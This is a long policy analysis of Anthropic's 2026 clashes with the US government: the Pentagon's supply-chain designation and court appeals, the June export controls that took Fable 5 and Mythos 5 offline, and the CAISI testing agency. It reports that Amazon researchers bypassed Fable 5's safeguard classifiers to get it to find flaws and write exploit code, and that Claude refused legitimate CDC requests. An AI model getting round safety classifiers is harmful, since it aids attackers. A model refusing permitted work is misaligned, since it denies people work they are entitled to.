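The difference in wording explains much of the split. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion at length, the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. It held that the law before it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because the same sentence of that law also lists sabotage and malicious functions, which suggested to her that Congress meant deceptive acts. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling lets the government treat ordinary licence terms as a security threat.

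The judges disagreed less on the technical question than the outcomes suggest. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. By the summer, the government no longer defended that claim before Lin. The appeals court relied on the military's continuing need for new versions, which Anthropic trains. Lin thought the Pentagon could protect itself by testing each new version before switching to it.

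The two courts disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The timing doesn't resolve this, because Anthropic refused the clause and criticised it publicly on the same day. Hegseth had tied the penalty to the clause in his ultimatum two days earlier, which supports the appeals court's view. But Amodei had already published an essay and given an interview on the subject, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Government lawyers also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever contract it had signed. If they were right, accepting Hegseth's terms would not have removed the danger. The best test would be how the government treated a company that refused the clause and kept quiet, but Hegseth told Anthropic that no other supplier had raised the same concerns.

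On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favored the executive, though these cases don't show how often the court declines to step in.

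### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case does not depend on anyone wanting to do something sinister with Claude. Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and elected leaders choose within those limits, but voters cannot remove a supplier's chief executive. If suppliers can forbid lawful uses, a commander has to know the contract as well as the law, and may have to ask permission at a critical moment. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the company's limits. The difficulty grows when one system combines products from five suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses.

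In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. The appeals court also took the worry seriously, writing of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

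An episode from 2025 gives the worry some support. Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military's version has no filter that can block a request, but the episode still shows that a model can obstruct legitimate government work without anyone intending it.

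Anthropic had a different argument for each of its limits. On surveillance, it said that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". Suppose an agency lawfully holds a file on each of 330 million people. A hundred analysts who each read 50 files a day would need about 180 years to read them all, so Congress had little reason to forbid the practice. A model could read them in days. A promise to obey the law is a weak safeguard in that case, because the law never dealt with the question.

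Anthropic wanted to limit Claude's use in weapons because it thought the model was not yet reliable enough to be trusted with lethal decisions, where a mistake could be grave. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the military conducts operations.

The surveillance argument is a good reason for Congress to act, but a weaker reason for a company to decide until Congress does. Anthropic could answer that it was only declining to sell its product for one purpose. The weapons argument also gives limited support for letting the company decide, since the Pentagon tests each version of Claude and could judge for itself when one is good enough. But a developer often knows more about how its model fails than a customer can learn from tests.

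The conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon was real, and it would probably have arisen even if the people involved had liked each other. Hegseth's January order applied to every supplier, and the private emails stayed respectful. But the conflict explains the end of the contract better than it explains the blacklist. Both sides could have kept their principles by ending the contract, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

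### Why ending the contract was not enough

The Pentagon's best reason for going further was that it got much of its Claude through contractors, who build the model into products they sell to the military. Ending one agreement with Anthropic would have left Claude in those products. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to studying every contractor's use. Lin replied that Michael never gave this reason in his memo, and that ordinary purchasing rules also cover subcontractors. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges that the government could simply choose not to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

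There is little evidence that officials took a drastic measure because their procedures offered nothing milder. They could have kept Claude off GenAI.mil, let the agreement expire, ended it early, or told contractors to remove Claude from particular systems. They could also have started the ordinary process for suspending a contractor, which gives the company notice and a chance to reply.

Government lawyers later described a milder restriction. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said that one of the two designations would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. If that restriction was enough to protect the military, Hegseth could have announced it on 27 February.

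An analysis on Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law, although the organizational process model predicts that an agency will use a familiar tool. Officials also skipped steps that the laws and regulations prescribe. One law requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered, but Hegseth sent six identical letters that discussed none. The regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The file relied instead on a four-page memo by Michael, who had been negotiating against Anthropic. The memo is dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the result.

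The decision had no independent check, and there is no sign that officials weighed alternatives, as a sound response would require. Procedure did matter in one respect. Hegseth had just announced a rule putting "any lawful use" into every AI contract, which made it awkward to quietly exempt one supplier.

The measures reached further than the conflict over limits or procurement routines can explain. Trump's order would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Hegseth's order would have barred a company from being a defence contractor if it used Claude for its customer service chatbot. Lin gave both examples in her March opinion, reprinted as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. The government later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. By then, more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted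 Anthropic with doubts about working with it.

### Hostility on the record

Officials were openly hostile to Anthropic. Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and mocked its "defective altruism", a play on the philanthropic movement effective altruism. In October 2025, before the ultimatum, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already written on X that Anthropic was using fear to win regulations that would favour it. His complaint was about policy, so it is evidence of political animosity more than of a personal grudge.

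Amodei was hostile too, at least in private. In a memo to staff on 27 February, he called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "straight up lies". He thought officials disliked Anthropic because it favoured AI regulation and had not supported Trump. The memo leaked the day after Hegseth signed the designation. Government lawyers later cited it, but there is no sign that officials had seen it when they decided on the designation.

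Michael's conduct is harder to interpret. On 2 March he wrote that relying on Claude would mean running a system "controlled by a hostile party". On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said, "I think we are very close here." He might have believed that a signed contract would restore trust, although the government's lawyers later argued otherwise. Lin concluded that officials wanted to punish Anthropic in public and would then have made a quiet deal. Under either interpretation, Michael does not seem to have feared sabotage much.

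Resentment would also explain why officials began to treat Anthropic differently even though the evidence about Claude had not changed. Claude's limits were already in place when the Pentagon cleared the company and praised the model, and the government's own file shows no supply chain concern before 2 March. Officials did learn something new from Anthropic's refusal about how it would behave under pressure. But Anthropic had been open about its limits, and that openness is a weak reason to suspect it of secret tampering.

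Animosity therefore seems to explain the breadth and tone of the measures, but the dispute itself arose from the conflict over limits. The president's wishes mattered as well. Federal agencies began cutting off Claude the day Trump ordered a government-wide ban, and a message inside the State Department gave the reason as "per POTUS". This fits Krasner's view that agencies comply when a president cares about an issue. But Hegseth had threatened such a ban three days earlier, so the idea may have come from the Pentagon.

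### Why OpenAI could settle

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on X that its agreement also reflected a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, and that the Pentagon already had these principles in law and policy. That wording may have made the deal possible, because a supplier that accepts limits the government says it already observes claims no authority over the military. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more. Since Hegseth's order required "any lawful use" in every AI contract, OpenAI presumably accepted that clause.

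The agreement reportedly also included a technical "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater", though he was talking about a competitor that had just taken his customer. If the layer does work, it is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's stated fears, because software that blocks requests is more likely to fail a soldier during an operation than a written promise that the supplier cannot enforce. This suggests that the Pentagon cared more about who had the final say than about whether the model might refuse.

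OpenAI also had better timing, because the Pentagon had just lost a supplier and had reason to show that it could find a replacement quickly. But others shared Anthropic's worry about the two uses. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, speaking for themselves and not their companies.

### Mythos and the government's two policies

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. According to a company declaration that the government did not rebut, Anthropic had already briefed senior officials at several agencies and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. Press reports in the court file said that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying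 it.

The day after the Glasswing announcement, the appeals court left one of the designations in force at the Defense Department, citing the risk of judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict". The department was defending its decision to exclude Anthropic in court while the NSA, one of its own agencies, was reportedly adopting the company's newest model. Lin noted that the government never explained why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

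The explanation is partly legal. Lin's March injunction had lifted Trump's order, and the administration then cleared the way for employees to use Claude again, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But the injunction did not require any agency to use Anthropic's products, and officials sought out Mythos for its capabilities.

Bureaucratic politics explains the two policies more simply than a deliberate strategy does. The NSA had an obvious use for a model that finds software flaws. Hegseth had publicly called the designation final and would have lost face by dropping it. His threat in February to use the Defense Production Act shows that even he thought Claude was valuable. Still, a unified government might have followed both policies on purpose, using Mythos to find software flaws while keeping Claude out of weapons, and it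 might also have kept the designation as a bargaining tool.

### What the quarrel meant for later warnings

Officials may let distrust from the dispute over terms of use affect how they judge whether a model can help attackers, even though the dispute provides no evidence either way. By August, the government's case before Lin had narrowed to the claim that it could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models. An official who believes that is likely to discount the company's claims that a bypass is minor or that a repair works. Testing the model would avoid this problem because it doesn't require trusting the developer.

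Anthropic also distrusted the government. By the end of March, officials had invoked national security against the company on the basis of four pages of reasoning, and a judge had found that the measures did not seem aimed at the stated concern. Anthropic therefore had grounds to suspect the motive behind any further restriction, even a justified one. If the government had a real warning about Anthropic, it would have to show its evidence to be believed, which is hard when the evidence is classified or the official is in a hurry.

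The Mythos briefings may have helped Anthropic by giving it contacts at agencies that understood its models. When Commerce put export controls on two of the company's models in June, officials therefore had recent reasons both to distrust Anthropic and to value its help. Showing that the quarrel influenced them would require evidence that they treated Anthropic more harshly than a rival whose model had an equally serious flaw.

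## The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 had extra safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. By Friday night both models were offline, because the Commerce Department had forbidden Anthropic to let foreigners use them.

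### From the release to the shutdown

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models. This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon, cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

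Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met on Friday morning. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that a White House official said the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". Around noon, officials asked to speak to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

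At about 1 p.m. officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. They mentioned a national security threat but gave no details, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Amodei joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and argued that the bypass was narrow. Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision, according to a Politico report that Nolan (2026) cites in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

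Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., about four hours after the ultimatum. Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the order would take the models offline for everyone. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. A US official told Axios that CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

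### How a limit on foreigners stopped everyone

Under the deemed export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's home country, even if it happens inside the United States. According to News Times, Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. "Foreign person" excludes permanent residents, though some press reports said the order covered them too.

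Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on a Friday evening. If 100 million of them were foreign, a check that caught 99 per cent would still have let a million through, each a possible violation. Login checks would also have missed some people who used the models through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, lists coding tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents among the places where a foreign employee might use a controlled model without knowing it.

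The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff until Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 on 26 June. For two weeks, the order barred some of the company's researchers from the models that officials wanted Anthropic to fix.

Lutnick cited two legal powers, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The first lets Commerce restrict technology that military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, might use. But the order covered every country, and Lutnick named no such use. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

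Remote use of a model is probably not an export. The deemed export rule applies when someone "releases" technology, and a Fable user receives answers but never the model's weights. Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The department could reply that foreign companies copy models through distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to huge numbers of questions. However, its rule exempts the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original program from it.

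In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, suggests a different theory, under which an answer that helps someone build attack tools is itself controlled technology. This could justify blocking such answers, but to block the whole model, Commerce would also have to show that the safeguards were failing. Rozenshtein still considers the legal framework plausible. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

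### What the two sides dispute

The administration's version comes mainly from anonymous officials, in articles such as Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a similar account under his own name on X, and Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) quotes it. Anthropic's version comes from people close to the company and from its own posts, beginning with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

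| Question | Officials and their allies | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Did officials object before the release? | An official told Axios that Anthropic knew a bypass could happen and released Fable 5 anyway | Anthropic told Axios that it had the government's explicit approval |
| How serious was the finding? | Fox Business reports that the bypass opened up the full cyber abilities of the stronger model | Anthropic saw only a few minor flaws that people already knew about |
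| Could other models do the same? | An official told Axios that no other model passed the bar Mythos had set | Anthropic got the same results from weaker models |
| Was Amodei reachable? | Officials told Cai and Haslett that he was said to be at a wellness retreat | A spokesperson called this "absolutely false"; a person close to the company said he was on the phone within 75 minutes |
| Did Anthropic refuse a fix? | Sacks wrote that Amodei refused | A source told Fox Business that the company never refused and had no details to act on |
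| Did suspected Chinese access matter? | One person told Albergotti that it was part of the reason | A spokesperson said the White House did not raise it in talks about the bypass |

Anthropic's claim of approval probably refers to something informal, because the June executive order gave officials no power to approve a release. The company had notified the government several times, and a source close to the company said nobody objected. Commerce had also tested Fable without finding significant concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article. Officials say they told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the order. But the order's testing process was not due to start until the end of July, as the blog post *The Once and Future Fable* points out,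 so Anthropic could not have gone through it.

The evidence that other models could do the same is fairly good. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight models, including ones from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, and all eight produced the same demonstration as Fable 5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it. Several officials also told the *Times* that the report was misleading because OpenAI's best model had the same capabilities. Their statement is stronger evidence than Anthropic's because they were undercutting their own administration.

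The opinions of outside experts are weaker evidence than the number of experts suggests. Nearly 80 security specialists wrote to Lutnick and Cairncross that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, as Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, but few of them can have seen Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, had read the report and called the government's response far out of proportion, but she had received the report from Anthropic.

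None of this fully answers the officials' worry. Fable 5 runs on the same model as Mythos 5, so a bypass that produced something trivial in one test might produce something much worse in the next. Anthropic replies that it had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, and that the bypass worked only on those. *The Once and Future Fable* proposes a test that could settle the matter, though nobody has published such a test. Researchers would take flaws that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not, then see whether the bypass let someone exploit them through Fable.

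People disagree about whether Anthropic refused the government's demands partly because they merge two demands into one. Officials wanted Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Anthropic did not withdraw the model when asked. Nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so on Friday Anthropic could only withdraw the model or defy the officials. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's first position was "this is not a real issue". A company can think a problem is minor and still be willing to fix it, but officials who heard that sentence could reasonably doubt that Anthropic was willing.

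Whether Amodei was hard to reach matters little, because even the longer delay in these accounts is about an hour, and Anthropic offered other senior people in the meantime.

#### China and the NSA

Suspicion about China seems to have mattered, though mostly through an earlier dispute over access to Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive the model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. *Wired*, quoted in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, identified it as SK Telecom, which denies any such link. Anthropic cut off SK Telecom's access when asked. The White House says it threatened export controls at that point, but a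 source close to Anthropic says Anthropic acted without any threat.

The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* treats this as a sign that officials may have had the order ready. The order's scope gives that idea some support, because it also covered Mythos 5. The weakness Amazon had found in Fable's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from trusted partners who already had it with fewer safeguards. Including Mythos 5 makes sense if officials were also worried about who those partners were. But they may have named both models because the two share the same weights and there was little time.

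The NSA had reportedly pushed for controls and looked at Amazon's findings, but the *Times* was told that NSA officials "were not involved in Friday's decision". These reports could all be true if the agency gave its opinion and others decided. Albergotti's claim that a China-linked group had got into Mythos is much less well supported, since it rests on one person who did not identify the group.

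### Why the warning went to the Treasury

White House officials sent Jassy to Bessent rather than to CAISI, which was the obvious place to send a technical finding about a model. CAISI had tested Anthropic's models and could have asked Amazon's researchers the right questions.

Bessent had been leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. He and Wiles had met Amodei in April, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). A source in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) said companies also trusted him. His formal role and his personal standing could each help explain the referral, so it is not evidence of which mattered more.

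Chance may also have played a part. NBC News' *Inside the Trump administration scramble* describes Jassy's remark as "only a passing reference". But a person familiar with Amazon told Cai and Haslett that the administration had asked the company for feedback on the model. If so, the finding would probably have reached the White House anyway. According to *The Once and Future Fable*, the *Financial Times* reported that Jassy had raised only general concerns about AI.

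Because of Jassy's position, the warning reached a cabinet secretary two days after the release, which few outside researchers could have managed. It was also more credible than a rival's complaint usually would be, because Amazon, though a competitor, had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the warning hurt the company. Other companies also called officials (at least five, according to Axios), but it is unclear whether they had found problems themselves or were passing on Amazon's.

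If the people familiar with Amazon are right, Jassy told Bessent that models from every leading developer worried him, but the order issued a day later covered only one developer. Part of his warning may have been lost before the order was written. A written report to CAISI would have taken longer, but the testers who read it would probably have tried the same requests on other companies' models.

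### Why officials used export controls

An "is-informed" letter takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. The Commerce Department had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, and officials had discussed export controls on Anthropic weeks before. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece opposing the order, calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

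The alternatives were slow, voluntary or legally awkward. The June order only invited companies to cooperate. Commerce could have added model weights to its general control list, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that did this. Treasury's sanctions powers have a statutory exception for informational materials, which might include a model's answers.

The organizational process model explains this choice well. Officials feared that anyone, including an American criminal, might misuse the bypass, but they wrote an order about foreigners because export law is about foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, everyone in the country with a US passport could still have used the bypass under the order. Lutnick's reported remark to Amodei suggests that he wanted a general shutdown and used the most readily available power that would produce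 one.

Agencies following a routine should do roughly what they did before, and Commerce had told industry for years that using software remotely was not an export. Someone senior therefore had to decide to extend export controls to remote use.

### The president, the rivals and the risk

A US official told Axios that Lutnick made his first call to Amodei at President Trump's direction, which supports Krasner's view that presidents get their way on matters they care about. Trump's intervention would have been hard to predict, though. In May, he had delayed the executive order to avoid endangering America's lead over China, and the version he signed on 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the month's policy as "a blur of zigs and zags". Unless the warning had changed his mind, a president with a settled wish for light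 regulation would not have ordered the harshest restriction yet on an AI company ten days after signing the executive order.

There was plenty of rivalry among his officials, but this is poor evidence that rivalry produced the order. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Lutnick had been out of favour and regained standing through the order, according to Axios' sources. But Bessent and Cairncross took the same side on Friday's calls, and an official who gains from a decision may have made it for other reasons. The governmental politics model also predicts a compromise, whereas officials asked for a complete withdrawal at 1 p.m. and had one by 10 p.m.

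The rational actor model explains the decision better than the comparison with other AI models first suggests. An official told Axios that the government would want to review any model at or above Mythos' level before release. Under that rule, it made sense to treat Fable 5 differently from GPT-5.5 even if both produced the same exploit in one test. In early July OpenAI was still holding back GPT-5.6 while it talked to the government, which suggests that officials applied something like this rule to other companies. The rational actor model cannot easily explain why officials waited, given that they knew before 9 June that a Mythos-level model was about to reach the public and that no safeguard is perfect.

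Resentment over the Pentagon dispute may have made officials less patient. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order on X, while Sacks denied any connection. A comparison with GPT-5.5 can't isolate the effect of resentment. GPT-5.5 matched the reported results and faced no controls, which looks like harsher treatment of Anthropic, but it did not have stronger abilities behind its safeguards.

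### Whether Tom Brown made a difference

Administration officials were happier once Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown had replaced Amodei in the talks, according to the *Wired* article *The Trump White House Is Over Anthropic's Dario Amodei*. One person said Brown was "not being a weirdo like Dario". But a source told Axios that nobody had replaced Amodei and Brown became more involved because he could go through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists.

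Judging by the dates, Brown's manner played a modest role at most. Politico's *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026) reports that he had several hours-long calls with Lutnick and Cairncross on the first weekend. The talks still reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted two more weeks. If Amodei's personality had been the main obstacle, the controls should have eased sooner. OpenAI's experience supports the same conclusion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, sat beside Trump at the G7 summit in France that month, but its new model was still waiting in July. However, OpenAI never received an order like Anthropic's, so good relations may have led to gentler treatment.

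During those two weeks, Anthropic changed the model's safeguards by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt notice of serious bypasses and computing power for joint research.

Officials also compromised. They had reportedly insisted at first on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible, but they accepted a classifier that stops 99 per cent of attempts. At that rate, if attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. This settlement looks much more like the bargaining Allison described than the original order does, and a negotiator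 who understood the technology would have made it easier to reach.

### The case for the officials

On Friday morning, officials had a warning about a model whose hacking abilities Anthropic itself called dangerous. The warning came from a company with good researchers and a large stake in Anthropic. Other companies had also called, and someone at the NSA had looked at the findings. The model was already on sale, and the bypass could leak at any time. *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*, a critical article in *The Atlantic*, quotes a White House spokesperson calling the problem "very serious" and acknowledges that wanting to act fast was not unreasonable.

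A pause does far less harm than the attack it might prevent, and officials asked for a voluntary one before they ordered anything. They could not safely publish a working bypass to justify their actions. In an essay that month, Amodei had argued that governments should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. Even *The Once and Future Fable*, which treats the finding as baseless, argues that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and disputed the reasons afterwards, because a future request may be justified.

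This is a strong argument for a pause over the weekend. It is a weaker argument for keeping the reasons from Anthropic, whose engineers could have explained or repaired the fault faster if they had known what it was. The company also had reason to be suspicious because of how the Pentagon had treated it. The argument hardly applies to Mythos 5, whose users were defending their own networks with it.

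### Scoring the response

| Test | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The finding arrives in time | Yes | A cabinet secretary heard of it two days after the release |
| Someone independent checks it | Weak at first, good later | The NSA had less than a day with Amazon's findings; it and CAISI tested the safeguards properly after the shutdown |
| Officials consider several options | Partly | They asked for a voluntary withdrawal first, but nothing suggests they weighed a longer deadline for repair or leaving Mythos 5 alone |
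| The measure fits the risk and the law | Doubtful | It covered all uses of two models because of a result that other models could match, on an untested reading of export law |
| People carry it out as intended | Yes, apparently | Lutnick reportedly wanted a complete shutdown, though his letter required only licences |
| Officials review and can reverse it | Mostly | Lutnick eased the order after 14 days and lifted it after 18, without publishing the criteria |

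Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for those criteria. In the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked who had done the technical evaluation and whether the department had tested other models against the same standard.

Some of the order's effects remained after it was lifted. Glasswing partners had lost two weeks of work on their defences, and a British MP said that UK hospitals had been piloting the technology when it became unavailable. An article in Lawfare argues that lost trust abroad will be hard to rebuild, and notes that a Japanese AI company was soon advertising a model free of "the risk of export controls".

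### What anonymous sources can establish

Nearly everyone who described the calls had an interest to protect. Officials had to justify an unprecedented order, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amazon wanted to keep good relations with both. People around Trump also have a history of leaking. *Trump anthropic feud mythos fable white house*, an article from *The Verge*, reports that aides used the press to undermine rivals and to put ideas in front of Trump. Hostile remarks about Cairncross or Bessent may therefore have been meant more to help one side in their quarrel than to describe it.

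Several articles making the same claim may also be only weak evidence for it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that an official would say Anthropic refused a fix if it did, and a 60 per cent chance if it didn't. A reader who initially thought the claim 50 per cent likely to be true should raise that only to 57 per cent. Four officials speaking independently would raise it to 76 per cent, but one official speaking to four reporters would leave it at 57. Readers usually cannot tell whether the articles rely on one official or several.

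The letters and their times are much more reliable evidence, as are statements that hurt the speaker's own side, such as the officials' criticism of Amazon's document. Together they support the view that the order was broader than the published finding justified, but they offer almost no evidence of motive. Kessler later testified that the order rested on Commerce's own evaluation, which is hard to reconcile with the report that the department's testing had found no significant concerns. Both could be true if Commerce tested Fable again between Thursday night and Friday afternoon.

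The results of such a test would be more useful than further interviews. If the bypass let users do things on 12 June that they could not do with GPT-5.5, the order fit the risk much better and Anthropic was wrong to keep Fable 5 online that afternoon. If officials had only Amazon's report and a quick opinion from the NSA, they could still defend asking for a pause but had little basis for a worldwide ban.

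## Which agency tests frontier models, and who may see the results

When officials shut down Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, they needed to know whether rival models could do the same things. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, existed to answer such questions. But on 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models. By the end of July CAISI had its third head since April, and by November its staff were reportedly answering to the White House. Agencies may have been fighting over model testing, which had suddenly become important, or the president may have decided to oversee it more directly.

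### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

President Biden's October 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* called for standardised evaluations of AI systems. Within days, Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute and put it inside NIST, the standards agency that had adopted the Clipper chip. The institute could not compel anyone to cooperate. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major models, and late that year it published the results of tests it had run with its British counterpart on one model from each company.

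President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the institute remained. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI that June, according to NIST. Commerce made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and gave it the lead on unclassified evaluations of national security risks. Biden had already told the NSA, in an October 2024 memorandum, to develop its own classified tests of how much models could help with cyber attacks.

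The unit became CAISSI after Trump began campaigning in September 2026 to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter's vocabulary while flights were grounded nationwide.

CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is small for this work. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic alone was worth up to $200 million, or 20 years of that budget. CAISI therefore depends heavily on companies' cooperation. By spring 2026 it also had testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May Commerce took down the part of its website describing them, without explanation. The removal makes it harder for outsiders to find out what the government may test, though it does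 not by itself end the agreements.

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the unit. The White House had him removed after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to hostility towards Anthropic. A Commerce official told The Daily Signal only that the department had decided on a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Barring a company's recent employees from judging its models is reasonable, but it would exclude many of the people who know how to test them.

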